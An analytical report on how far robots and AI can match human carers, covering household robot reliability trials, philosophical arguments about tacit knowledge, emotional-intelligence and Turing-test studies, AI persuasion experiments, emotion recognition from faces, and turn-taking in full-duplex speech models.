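Robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people, but Rivière and Denain do not regard speed as the main obstacle. They argue that robots can work 20 hours a day, and that nobody minds a slow laundry robot if they are out of the house. The longer hours only partly make up for the slowness. Twenty hours is 2.5 times an eight-hour shift, so a robot that takes five times as long as a person does half as much work in a day. The laundry argument does not apply to care, because the person being helped has to wait for the robot to finish.

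### The Robot Olympics

Holson also proposed a "Robot Olympics" of fifteen tasks that Brooks says any eight-year-old could do. In one, a humanoid must hang up a man's shirt that starts with a sleeve inside out, and fasten at least one button. In another, it must clean peanut butter off its own hand. Brooks regarded the tasks as a good measure of how far robots were from general dexterity.

The company Physical Intelligence soon attempted some of the Olympic tasks with robot arms and a robot foundation model, a large network trained on broad data and then adapted to control robots on particular tasks. Rivière and Denain put its average reliability across the tasks it tried at about 52%. The company says it collected less than nine hours of task-specific data for most of them.

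One of the company's robots put a key into a lock and turned it, taking about five times as long as a person would. Holson called this "a crazy hard precision skill especially without any force sensing". The demonstration shows that a robot can do by sight some tasks that people do largely by feel. But the robot lined up the key without looking at the keyhole, so Rivière and Denain suspect it had trained on those particular locks. The company showed no success with others, whereas a child who has learned to open one front door can usually open the neighbour's.

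### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Figure tested whether its robots' skills would transfer to new homes. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in robots running a new model, Helix 2.5, with no training in those homes.

Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) gives the rules. The robot had three jobs:

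- **Tidying a living room** meant putting 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, at no more than a minute per toy.
- **Folding towels** meant bringing the four corners within an inch of one another, in at most three minutes per towel.
- **Making a bed** meant getting the pillows and both corners of the duvet into the top third of the bed, with the cover smooth, and allowed a minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet.

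Figure kept the toys, towels and bedding out of the data used to train the robot on its tasks. It set the scoring rules beforehand and used the same version of the model for a given job in every home. A job counted as a success only if the robot finished all of it without a person having to step in for safety.

Figure calls this a "zero-shot" test. The term can mislead, because the robot had already practised all three jobs elsewhere and only the homes and objects were new to it.

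The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts (56%), according to *Figure отговори на критиките на Мъск*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg. Figure also trained a version with the same design and task data but without the earlier training on Index, its collection of videos of people doing everyday activities. That version succeeded 9% of the time. Since nothing else differed, the comparison is good evidence that training on the videos helped the robot work in new homes.

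Figure chose the jobs, ran the trials and did the counting. Gulf News notes that nobody has independently peer-reviewed the results, and when Dir.bg covered the company again in late November 2026, its evidence was still Figure's own count. The strict rules make the 56% more credible than a typical promotional video, but a test by an outside group that picked its own homes and towels would be more credible still.

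A year earlier Brooks had singled out Figure for thinking that a robot could learn from video of people. The trial suggests that such video is at least somewhat useful, contrary to his view. But it barely tests dexterity, because handling toys, towels and duvets doesn't require much. Holson had explained that a robot can fold towels by sight, using simple pinching grips, with a precision of 1 to 3 cm. Figure's own standard for a folded towel is within that range, at an inch (about 2.5 cm). A trial with keys, buttons and matches in 30 unfamiliar homes would be a much better test of Brooks's claim.

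### From one success to a useful robot

A video of a robot doing a task once shows that the machine is physically capable of it, but not how many attempts came before, how much the set-up helped or whether a person was controlling it. At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus humanoids served drinks and chatted with guests while remote operators controlled some of their actions. Tesla did not explain this during the presentation, according to Dir.bg.

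In November 2026 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that existing humanoids would fail to pick up an apple if someone moved the table. Figure answered with a 41-second clip in which its robot picks up an apple, a man moves the table, and the robot finds the apple again. The clip shows that at least one humanoid can do this, but not how often it would succeed with another table or fruit. The 420 household trials, which include failures, are far more informative.

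Small differences in reliability become large ones over a long job. Suppose, for illustration, that tidying a living room had the overall success rate of 56%, that there were 14 toys, and that each was an independent chance to fail. If *p* is the chance of dealing with one toy successfully, then

*p*¹⁴ = 0.56, so *p* ≈ 0.96.

The robot would fail with about one toy in 25. On the same assumptions, the version without pretraining would have *p* ≈ 0.84, so raising the success rate per toy from 84% to 96% is enough to raise the rate of finishing the room from 9% to 56%. To finish the room 99% of the time, the robot would need *p* ≈ 0.9993, or one failure in about 1,400 toys. A robot can therefore look nearly perfect in a short clip and still be far from dependable. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* calls 56% too low for everyday chores and reports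 that Figure does not consider general humanoid robotics solved.

Some robots are highly reliable, but mostly on tasks that don't require them to adapt to new objects or places. A DYNA Robotics robot ran for 24 hours without human help and folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate. In three months, commercial customers received over 200,000 towels folded by the company's robots, and DYNA reports that 99% passed for quality. DYNA has also shown its robots folding unfamiliar clothes and working in other places, but the 99% figures come from simple, uniform napkins and towels. Physical Intelligence has handled more variety, folding 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, but its success rate is lower on difficult clothes.

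If a machine's skills don't transfer, it needs more training for each new task or building. A factory with one repeated job may accept that, but a household will not accept retraining for a different duvet. Rivière and Denain therefore treat transfer as the main bottleneck, and advise against assuming that a skill will transfer unless someone has tested it.

Experiments by Physical Intelligence with an earlier model, π0.5, suggest that transfer depends on recordings from robots in many other homes and, to a lesser extent, on images and text from the web. The full model followed instructions 94% of the time in tests that went beyond its training data. This fell to 33% when the company retrained the model without the recordings from other homes, and to 80% without the web data. Removing the web data barely changed success on familiar material, which went from 83% to 82%. Testing only on familiar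 material could therefore hide the value of the web data.

How reliable a robot has to be also depends on what happens when it fails. The Chinese technology site 智东西 notes in *Figure新模型来了* (2026) that in one of Figure's videos, the robot misses the last toy, changes its angle and gets it on the second attempt. The mistake delays the robot by only a few seconds, because the toy stays on the floor. Rivière and Denain consider cooking especially hard partly because its timing makes some mistakes impossible to undo. Lifting a person is worse in this respect, because the robot will not get a second attempt if it loses its grip as the woman's knees give way.

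## Can a machine learn social skills that people cannot put into words?

A robot that never dropped anyone would still be a bad carer if it pulled back a woman's covers without warning or kept chatting while she was in pain. Human carers mostly avoid such mistakes, though none could write down everything that helps them do so. Some philosophers and sociologists have concluded that computers cannot learn this kind of skill, however good their sensors are.

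### Knowing more than we can tell

The scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the term "tacit knowledge". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes his slogan, "we can know more than we can tell", and his example of a familiar face, which people can pick out among a million others without being able to say how. Fjelland (2020), in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, recalls two more of Polanyi's examples. Swimmers stay afloat partly by never quite emptying their lungs, and few of them know it. Cyclists who start to fall to the left steer left, and the curve brings them upright. Polanyi even gave a formula for the curve:

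r ∼ v² / α

Here r is the curve's radius, v is the speed and α is the angle of imbalance. If the speed doubles and the angle stays the same, the radius must be four times as large. Cyclists don't calculate this while riding, and knowing the formula would not make them ride better.

The slogan could mean that the person with the skill can't explain it, or that nobody ever could. Cyclists can't explain how they balance, but Polanyi partly explained it with a formula. The sociologist Harry Collins has remarked that a robot with much faster reactions than a person's might be able to ride by following that formula. Similarly, someone who studied a carer might be able to explain how she calms people down, even if she can't.

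### Rules that need more rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that programmers could never capture such skills in rules. Suppose a programmer gives a robot carer the rule "Tell people before you touch them". The rule shouldn't apply when someone is falling, so she adds an exception for emergencies. The robot then needs a rule for what counts as an emergency, and that rule will contain words that need rules of their own. If people needed another rule to apply each rule, they could never begin to act. They do act, so at some point their skill must rest on something other than rules.

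*Dreyfus Class Presentation* (1998), teaching notes on his work, traces this regress to Ludwig Wittgenstein and points out how hard it is to define even a chair. A beanbag chair has no legs, and people sit on bicycle seats, which aren't chairs.

Dreyfus and his brother Stuart also thought that only beginners rely on explicit rules. They argued that experts who try to state what they know usually fall back to a lower level of skill. That was a serious problem for the "expert systems" of the 1980s, which programmers built by interviewing experts.

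Machine learning does not require an expert to put a skill into words. A neural network that is learning to tell cats from dogs begins by guessing. After each labelled photograph, the training program slightly adjusts the numbers inside the network to make the right answer more likely. Nobody has to state how cats differ from dogs. The computer still follows rules, but they are rules of arithmetic, which it carries out without interpreting them, so it needs no further rules for how to apply them. Dreyfus was right that hand-written rules would not be enough, but he was wrong if he meant that a digital computer could therefore never have the skill.

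Dreyfus's early work left some room for this. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) wrote that progress on some kinds of intelligent activity would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only existing prototype. Instead, researchers developed a different sort of program, loosely inspired by the brain, that runs on ordinary digital computers.

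Fjelland accepts that neural networks can handle tacit knowledge. He cites AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 at Go, a game in which expert players often can't say more about a position than that it has "good shape". But he defends Dreyfus's broader claim that computers cannot become intelligent because they have no body, childhood or culture. He argues that Go is a closed world with fixed rules, and that computers are not in the world that people share.

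Part of his evidence is a conversation with Mitsuku, a prize-winning chatbot. He asked whose hand he would be holding if they shook hands. Mitsuku answered correctly and called the question dumb, but couldn't explain why it was dumb. Mitsuku worked mainly from hand-written patterns, though, so its failure supports Dreyfus's argument about rules but is weak evidence about machines that learn.

Fjelland also borrows a story from the writer Theodore Roszak. A skilled psychiatrist works hard to help patients who are suicidal, have nightmares or believe that people are watching them and mean to hurt them, yet they all get worse. Then we learn that his office is in Buchenwald. The story shows that nobody can understand the patients without knowing where they are. But a single sentence gives that context to readers who have never been in a concentration camp, so the story is poor evidence that text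 can't supply it.

A machine that learns from examples can pick up the wrong cue. Fjelland describes a system that told huskies from wolves with 90% accuracy. Its developers discovered that it was relying on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. A machine that learned a social skill from examples could make the same kind of mistake, and people might not notice until the circumstances changed.

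### How close to stand in a lift

Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what stops people from making it explicit.

*Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people simply haven't passed on. They may be keeping it secret, or may not realize that someone else needs it. Collins found many examples among scientists trying to copy a new laser in the 1970s, none of whom succeeded from written instructions alone. Collins and Thorne (2026) explain in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that the obvious place for the capacitor, a heavy component, was on the bench, but the laser would not work with it there. Groups with a working laser hung the capacitor upside down above the electrode, which kept the connecting lead short. People could follow this tradition without knowing why it mattered, and physicists only later described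 it in general terms.

*Somatic* tacit knowledge is physical skill that a person has but cannot explain, such as balancing on a bicycle. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by taking part in that society. A cyclist needs it to ride in traffic. In a passage quoted by Knowledge Problem (2010), Collins says that individuals can only "borrow" such knowledge. His example is language, which its speakers change without any one of them being in charge.

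Most skills combine all three. For example, a visitor who gets into an office lift with one stranger in it has to decide where to stand.

Someone new to the building may not know that the regulars keep the left side of the lift clear because a post trolley is wheeled in at the third floor. Nobody has mentioned it because everyone who works there knows. This is relational knowledge, and one sentence would be enough to teach it to a person or a robot.

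She also judges the gap between her shoulder and the stranger's without measuring it, and shifts her weight as the lift brakes to avoid bumping into him. She couldn't explain how she does either. A robot could do both with a distance sensor and a balance controller, much as a robot cyclist might use Polanyi's formula.

How far apart people should stand is collective knowledge. Half a metre is normal in a crowded lift. When only two people are in the lift, that distance can be alarming, though it is fine between friends and may be fine between strangers if one is reaching for the buttons. The norm also changes over time. In the summer of 2020, during the Covid pandemic, a distance that had been polite in January could seem reckless, and many people waited for the next lift. Standards later relaxed at different speeds in different places, without anyone announcing the new distance.

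Collins and Thorne make a related distinction between a salute and a greeting. A soldier can salute with the same movement every time, but a greeting has to change with the situation, because the same gesture can come across as friendly, hostile, mad or a joke. A robot that always stood 80 cm away would be treating distance as a salute, when it is more like a greeting.

Collins believes that people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but not collective knowledge, at least "as far as we can foresee". He adds that some genius might explain social life tomorrow. His claim is therefore less absolute than that of Fjelland, who thinks AGI is impossible in principle.

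*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that Collins classifies tasks rather than knowledge. On his scheme, a cyclist's knowledge becomes less tacit when someone elsewhere builds a robot that can ride a bicycle, even though the cyclist hasn't changed. This is a fair objection if the subject is knowledge, but a classification of tasks is what we need when asking what machines can do. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) argues that Collins confuses the social with the collective, because his evidence shows only that people learn by interacting. If so, a machine would need plenty of interaction with people, but there would be no separate group knowledge for it to acquire.

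### Fluency through talk alone

Dreyfus listed a body, a childhood and a culture together, but Collins separates them. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) argues that someone who talks long enough with the members of a group can become fluent in its way of thinking without being able to do what they do. He calls this interactional expertise. He points out that people with serious physical disabilities become fluent speakers, which they couldn't do if fluency required doing every activity they talk about.

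He and his colleagues test the idea with imitation games. A judge who belongs to a group questions two hidden people, one a real member and the other pretending to be one, and tries to tell them apart. Passing as someone with brown hair is easy because it only takes a lie, but passing as a member of a profession or religion is much harder because the judge can ask about things that members know without ever having stated them.

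Collins, who has studied gravitational-wave physicists for 45 years without being one, has twice passed as one. In the first test, reported in 2006, nine researchers compared his written answers with a physicist's. Seven couldn't tell who the physicist was, and the other two thought it was Collins. In other tests, colour-blind people, who have heard talk about colour all their lives, passed as people with normal colour vision, but people without perfect pitch, who have rarely heard others discuss it, failed to pass as people who have it.

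These games test only what people can say. Collins's answers don't show that he could repair a detector, and every player had a human body and upbringing. Still, the games are good evidence that people can learn much more of a practice through talk than Dreyfus's list suggests. If Collins is right, a nurse on a telephone advice line could learn from years of conversation with carers how to advise them on lifting someone, even if she was never strong enough to do it herself. A machine that took part in the same conversations might learn this too. Collins says that language is powerful enough to remove much of the need for robots.

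### Does understanding others take a bodily self?

Lee, in *Why AI needs a physical body to reach its potential*, disagrees. He argues that understanding someone else's thoughts requires modelling that person as a self, which in turn requires having a sense of self. This sense includes a point of view, a map of the space around one's body and a repertoire of familiar actions. A designer can't install it, because the point of view would then be the designer's. Lee concludes that a machine needs a robot body to understand people, and has to learn through that body roughly as an infant does.

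Lee's example doesn't depend much on bodies. When Sally says that John likes Zoe but thinks that Zoe finds him unsuitable, a listener has to keep track of who thinks what about whom, but not where anyone's eyes are. A bodily viewpoint matters more for the frail woman on the edge of her bed, who can't see the carer's hand behind her back and may be frightened by its touch. Even there, Lee shows at most that the machine must represent where bodies are and what they can sense. It might do that by calculating her line of sight, as a video game does for its characters. Shared experience surely helps people understand one another, but carers also learn to help patients with paralysis or dementia without having had either condition.

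William Hasselberger bases his argument on caring about one's life rather than on having a body. In his New Atlantis essay *Can Machines Have Common Sense?* (2021), he argues that people understand grief, guilt or betrayal partly because they know from their own experience why these matter. He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that "computers don't give a damn". Hasselberger also argues that conversation is hard to automate because it has no fixed objective. Two people in a lift may start talking to pass the time and end up on a subject that neither expected.

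Language models have largely avoided the problem of the missing objective, because predicting text is the same task whether the speakers are flirting, bargaining or passing the time. Haugeland's point is harder to dismiss, but it concerns what a machine is, not how well it can respond. The woman may well mind being comforted by something that doesn't care about her, and that would be a reason for her to want a human carer even if the machine's social skills were perfect.

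### Can mathematics capture a conversation?

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith offer a mathematical argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022).

1. An AGI would have to converse as people do, on any subject and in any situation.
2. Human conversation comes from complex systems, namely brains interacting with one another and their surroundings. Such systems keep changing, and each remark can alter what the next one means, so past conversations are not a representative sample of future ones.
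3. No mathematical model can capture a system like this well enough to reproduce its behaviour, whether people write the equations or a computer learns them from data.
4. Computers can only run mathematical models, so no computer can be an AGI.

The third step is the weak point. Nobody can predict a conversation in detail, including the people having it. The carer doesn't know what the woman will say next. She only has to give a suitable answer when she hears it, and many different answers would do. A machine that took the carer's place would have the same task, which is functional replication, not a simulation of both brains.

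Children learn to talk from a limited sample of past conversations and manage in new ones, which the argument also seems to rule out. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that a brain is not a computer running a model. But they would then have to replace the claim that no learner can handle changing systems with a claim about computers in particular, which is what they set out to prove.

Landgrebe and Smith argued in 2019 that machine learning, despite its success in translation, could not be extended to human dialogue. Language models have since learned to converse on a very wide range of subjects. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that this falls short of human conversation in its full generality, but if any remaining failure is enough to defend the claim, almost no evidence could count against it. Their more limited warning, that patterns learned from past conversations may stop holding, is still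 sensible.

### Living among people whose norms change

That warning is close to Collins's main objection, which is that learning from the internet does not amount to growing up in a society. He does think neural networks come much nearer to human socialisation than older programs did, because a network can learn from new writing as society changes, while hand-written rules stay the same.

Collins speculates that children first acquire a sense of truth from their families, who restrict what they hear and consistently call the same things by the same names. The internet, by contrast, offers every opinion at once. He argues that even a conscious child would form no stable picture of the world if it could miraculously read from birth and had only the internet to learn from. AI companies use human ratings to correct their models' answers after initial training, and Collins compares the programmers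 to surrogate parents who arrive late.

Collins offers no experiment to support the story about children, and he calls it speculation. He and Thorne give more concrete evidence for the importance of spoken conversation. Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a professionally written paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors, and asked whether they would follow it up. They chose not to, because they had never heard of the journal or the author, the style seemed wrong, and the paper looked like a typical attack on relativity. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements largely by talking in small groups, which language models can't join.

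Some of the physicists' reasons leave traces in print, such as the author's record, the journal's standing and its habit of citing itself. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might "stumble on similar demarcation criteria" from text alone, but they add that a purely statistical filter would also reject every radical new idea. A stronger example for their argument would be a judgement that a group began making last month and that nobody has yet written down.

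The lift in 2020 is such a case. A network trained on videos from 2019 would have stood too close, because the right distance changed after its training. A model with web access could soon have found the official advice to keep two metres apart. The later relaxation would have been harder to look up, since people worked it out through small steps back and raised eyebrows. The version of ChatGPT that Collins criticised in his 2024 paper had training data ending in 2021. A referee objected that later models updated themselves continually, and Collins asked how. Web search and frequent retraining now narrow the gap, but neither lets a model take part in person as people work out a new norm.

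Learning from examples therefore answers Dreyfus's objection more fully than Collins's. A network can learn unstated norms if it has examples of them, but the newest norms have the fewest examples. A person who returns after ten years abroad has the same problem and solves it by watching, getting things slightly wrong and noticing how others react. A machine would have to do the same and retain what it learned.

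None of this makes the task impossible. Collins and Thorne themselves imagine placing a model that understands speech among physicists to learn their ways, as Collins did. They think it would first need a structured upbringing, including a general apprenticeship in physics, and they worry about who would control what it heard. These conditions are demanding, but they concern how a machine learns and from whom, and engineers could try to meet them.

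A robot would also face a difficulty that an immigrant or a new employee does not, because the proper distance between two people in a lift may not be proper between a person and a robot. People have hardly begun to settle how far apart a person and a robot should stand, so a robot can't learn this from recordings of human passengers, however many there are.

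## How well do machines read and respond to people?

Social attunement involves several skills that researchers can test separately, and machines do very well on some of them and badly on others. For example, a nurse on a telephone advice line might take a call from a woman whose mother fell in the night. The nurse has to notice that the caller is more frightened than she admits, come across as someone worth talking to, persuade her to get help, and stay quiet while the caller searches for a word. A carer at the bedside also has to read faces and movements.

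### Feelings in written scenes

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six language models five tests that psychologists use to measure emotional intelligence. Each question describes a scene and offers a choice of answers. In one, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. In another, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before the test-taker's next meeting. The options range from cancelling the meeting to telling him it is too important to miss.

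Each model took each test ten times. The human scores come from the tests' original validation studies, which each had 112 to 200 participants.

| What the test asks | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| What someone in a short scene feels | 60% | 78% |
| Which two emotions someone in a longer story feels | 67% | 85% |
| What someone in a distressing situation should do | 52% | 78% |
| How to handle one's own feelings at work | 56% | 86% |
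| How to deal with a colleague's or client's feelings | 45% | 75% |

The models may have seen some of the questions during training, because the full question lists for the first three tests are online. Leaked answers are probably not the main reason for the high scores, though, because the models' lead was largest on the two copyrighted workplace tests at the bottom of the table, at 30 percentage points each. Copyright doesn't guarantee that those questions stayed out of the training data.

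A more serious worry is that the tests reward textbook answers. Experts or psychological theories determine which answers count as correct, and the models have presumably read a lot of psychology. The test about one's own feelings asks what the test-taker would think if her boss complained after she had finished an important project. It gives credit for remembering the client's praise, and none for deciding that the boss is always unfair. Someone who chooses the second answer may know it is unhelpful and be honestly reporting what she would think, whereas a model has no boss and can pick the recommended thought.

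Schlegel and colleagues treat this steadiness as an advantage, since people who know how to respond well don't always do so when they are tired or upset. That is a fair point about a nurse at the end of a night shift. But they caution that real situations are often ambiguous or incomplete, and that the tests come from Australia and Switzerland. The results are good evidence that models know what people tend to feel in a clearly described situation. A nurse on the telephone has no such description and has to work out what the caller feels from a shaky voice and some evasive answers.

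### Passing as a person

In the standard Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a program at the same time, then decides which is the person. If the judge can't tell them apart, the program should win half the time. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports that three AI systems won at least 50% of their games when suitably prompted. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 won 73% and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B won 56%, but performance fell sharply when the researchers didn't tell the models to adopt a persona.

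A perfect imitation would win 50% of the games, so 73% means that GPT-4.5 fitted the judges' idea of a person better than the real people did. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* reports Bergen's view that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a system seems. In the games that Jones and Bergen first reported in 2025, each conversation lasted only five minutes, which leaves little time for the kind of mistake a friend might make, such as forgetting what someone was worried about last week.

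As in Collins's imitation games, a judge who shares a culture with the person should be harder to fool. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Turing test held in Finnish, a language the researchers had expected to make imitation harder. In 36 games, the judges' final answers were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The model passed by the standard the researchers had set in advance. With so few games, though, the result is compatible with judges being right anywhere from about a third to two-thirds of the time.

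Speech is much harder to fake than text. In *Human or Machine*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded volunteers talking with nine speech systems in English or Chinese for about 20 to 60 seconds at a time. They then asked 397 people to listen to these recordings, along with conversations between two humans, and judge whether the second speaker was human.

| Second speaker | How often listeners thought it was human |
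|---|---|
| Person speaking English | 87% |
| Person speaking Chinese | 70% |
| The nine speech systems | 7% to 31% |

People could tell the systems from humans by how they sounded rather than by what they said. Li and colleagues had people rate the conversations on 18 qualities, and the systems came close to humans on logic and on remembering what the other speaker had said. They did badly on rhythm, stress and emotional expression, and they rarely hesitated, said "um" or took an audible breath. These systems date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

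Li and colleagues also made the test easier by not requiring the systems to get the timing right, and the systems still failed. They evened out the gaps between speakers and removed many of the human conversations with interruptions, because many speech systems could not yet interrupt as people do.

A system can be good with people without passing as human. A nurse with a flat voice can still be a good listener, and a caller might prefer a machine that sounds like a machine. But the rhythm and stress of speech carry information, and a system that kept a cheerful voice while someone described her mother's fall would be failing to respond to how she felt.

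### Changing people's minds

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI model or a person who argued for the policy, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told whether their partner was an AI or a person. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against that of a non-political chat.

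| Compared with | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 4.1 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | 4.2 |

The debaters chose the topics, had eight paid hours to prepare, and could win up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points, and AI's effect was more than 50% larger. In the fourth experiment, canvassers and AI tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the non-political chat, canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and AI by about 21p.

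AI seems to have won partly because it wrote more and faster, as the last row of the table suggests. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, it only tied with the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable factual claims, averaging about 12 per conversation instead of about 37. Across the groups, the number of claims strongly predicted how far people changed their minds, and did so better than the number of accurate claims.

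So AI's advantage came mainly from how much it could say, with little sign that it came from reading the other person well. Giving someone many facts might well persuade them, but few people would call that attunement. Other research supports this explanation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which factual content mattered most, while studies of tailoring messages to the individual conflict, with one finding a clear benefit and another only a small one.

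The results also count against the idea that a human feel for people makes persuaders more effective. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values, or questions and careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the others, and AI outperformed them by 6.0 points. In the charity experiment, people rated AI as more empathetic than the canvassers. That rating is hard to interpret, because people who have just been convinced may rate their partner highly on everything. Longer messages may also raise such ratings. When the researchers limited the AI's speed and message length, people's ratings of how well it understood them fell by 6.8 points.

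The persuaders and participants were strangers, and everyone had to type, so the canvassers could not use their voices or faces. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither group's effect on donations was detectable by about four and a half months.

### Seeing what is going on between two people

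All the evidence so far, apart from the speech test, concerns text, but the carer has to judge what is happening from what she sees, often in a second or two.

*Modeling dynamic social vision reveals gaps between deep learning and the humans* (2025), by the cognitive scientists Kathy Garcia and Leyla Isik and their colleagues, compared more than 350 image, video and language models with human responses to three-second videos of people doing everyday things together. Some volunteers had rated features of each video, such as whether the people were communicating, and others had watched the videos in a brain scanner. The researchers tested how well each model's internal states could predict the ratings and the brain responses.

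Many vision models predicted ratings of the physical scene about as well as the noise in the data allowed, but they were poor at predicting judgements about social interaction. Language models predicted those judgements better, although they received only human-written captions of the videos. They still did badly at predicting activity in the brain areas that seem to specialise in moving, social scenes. Video models did better than image models in some of those areas.

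This suggests that machines struggled to turn moving images into a description such as "she is comforting him". Once a person had written the description, a language model could interpret it fairly well, as in the emotional intelligence tests. But most of the networks in the study were much smaller than today's leading multimodal models, so the gap may have narrowed.

People still did better than machines in a newer comparison. *Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning* (2026) asked people and models that combine vision and language to predict whether someone near a robot would interact with it. It scored them with F1, which reaches 1 only if the judge identifies everyone who will interact and raises no false alarms. Five people who watched video averaged 0.77, and the best scored 0.90. The models scored lower and had trouble combining timing, position and social cues. These results are preliminary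 and come from a handful of people.

The human judges often disagreed with one another. Among the four who saw only moving stick figures, answers had an average correlation of 0.42. Among those who saw the person's actual appearance, the average correlation was 0.26, though they were more accurate on average. They got useful information from appearance but drew different conclusions from it.

### Can anyone read a face?

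Software companies have sold programs that they say can tell how people feel from their faces, but this claim is disputed. In 2019, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 studies and concluded that facial movements are not a reliable guide to emotion. Barrett says the evidence shows that angry people scowl less than 30% of the time. People also scowl when they are concentrating, in pain or hearing a bad joke.

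A rough calculation shows how little a scowl might reveal. Suppose a woman is angry 5% of the time. She scowls 30% of the time when she is angry and 10% of the time when she isn't. These assumptions give three further figures:

- angry and scowling: 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5% of the time
- scowling but not angry: 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of the time
- chance that she is angry, given a scowl: 1.5 / (1.5 + 9.5), or about 14%

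A program that reported anger whenever someone scowled would be wrong about six times out of seven, and it would miss 70% of the cases in which people were angry. Better cameras would not help, because a scowl alone doesn't show whether someone is angry.

A good carer does better because she uses more than the face. She knows that the woman's left hip is sore and that the scowl appeared when the woman rolled onto it. A machine could use the same context if it were told about the hip and could see which way the woman rolled. So the review is a strong argument against software that works from faces alone, but it doesn't identify anything humans can do that machines can't.

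It should also make readers wary of claims that machines have matched people at recognising emotion. Schlegel and colleagues cite a 2018 article that makes this claim about video, audio and text. Researchers often score such systems by whether they agree with human viewers' labels, so when the viewers are wrong about what someone feels, a machine that makes the same mistake is marked correct.

### Knowing when to speak

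The gap between turns in a conversation is usually about 0.2 seconds. A 2009 study of ten languages found that the average ranged from almost nothing in Japanese to about half a second in Danish. Preparing to say even a single word takes about 0.6 seconds, so someone who replies after 0.2 seconds must have started preparing at least 0.4 seconds before the other person stopped. Listeners do this by predicting when the speaker will finish.

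Older voice assistants wait for silence before answering. If they wait too long, they seem slow, and if they answer too soon, they cut people off while they are thinking. Engineers call these systems half-duplex because, like walkie-talkies, they can't listen and talk at once. Full-duplex models can. *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (2026) describes one of them, Moshi, as combining parallel streams of audio with an inner monologue in text.

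Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai, works in steps of 80 milliseconds. At each step, it takes in the user's latest audio and produces the next piece of its own, which can be silence. It also predicts the text of what it is about to say, which helps keep its speech coherent. The model learns from recorded conversations when to speak and when to stay silent, and no separate component controls turn-taking.

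Researchers often test these systems with Full-Duplex-Bench, which *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) describes. Its first version has four parts:

- staying silent when the user merely pauses
- making small listening noises such as "mm-hm", known as backchannels, without taking over
- replying when the user has finished
- responding when the user interrupts

A later version of the benchmark adds cases with background voices or someone else talking to the user. A robot carer would face these whenever the user's daughter visited. *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to French, predicts that handling pauses will depend least on the language, because the system mainly has to detect silence, and that handling interruptions will depend on it most, because the system has to understand what the user now wants.

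*D2* (2026) reports results for a method of turning half-duplex models into full-duplex ones. The model processes sound in chunks, and the table includes results for its shortest and longest chunk sizes and for a competing system.

| System | Replies when the user finishes | Average delay | Takes its turn after an interruption | Stays silent during a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-D2, 80 ms chunks | 99.2% | 0.52 s | 99.5% | 21.3% |
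| Qwen3-Omni-D2, 320 ms chunks | 100% | 0.71 s | 99.5% | 25.5% |
| BayLing-Duplex | 85.7% | 5.57 s | 100% | 72.2% |

D2 appears to do very well in the first three columns of results, apart from delays a few times longer than the human average. But the last column shows that it starts talking during about three out of four of the pauses in which it should wait. These scores need to be read together, because a system that spoke at every silence would score 100% on replying and 0% on pauses. BayLing-Duplex is much better at waiting through pauses, but it takes more than five seconds to answer, and a system that slow will wait through many short pauses regardless of what it has understood. People can reply quickly and still wait through pauses because they use the speaker's words and tone to predict whether more is coming.

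Backchannels, the small noises people make to show they are listening, cause similar trouble. *TurnBench* (2026) tested 14 systems on several kinds of conversation and found that they mistook other sounds for interruptions most often in casual talk, where backchannels are common. A robot carer that stopped talking every time the listener murmured "mm" would soon become tiring.

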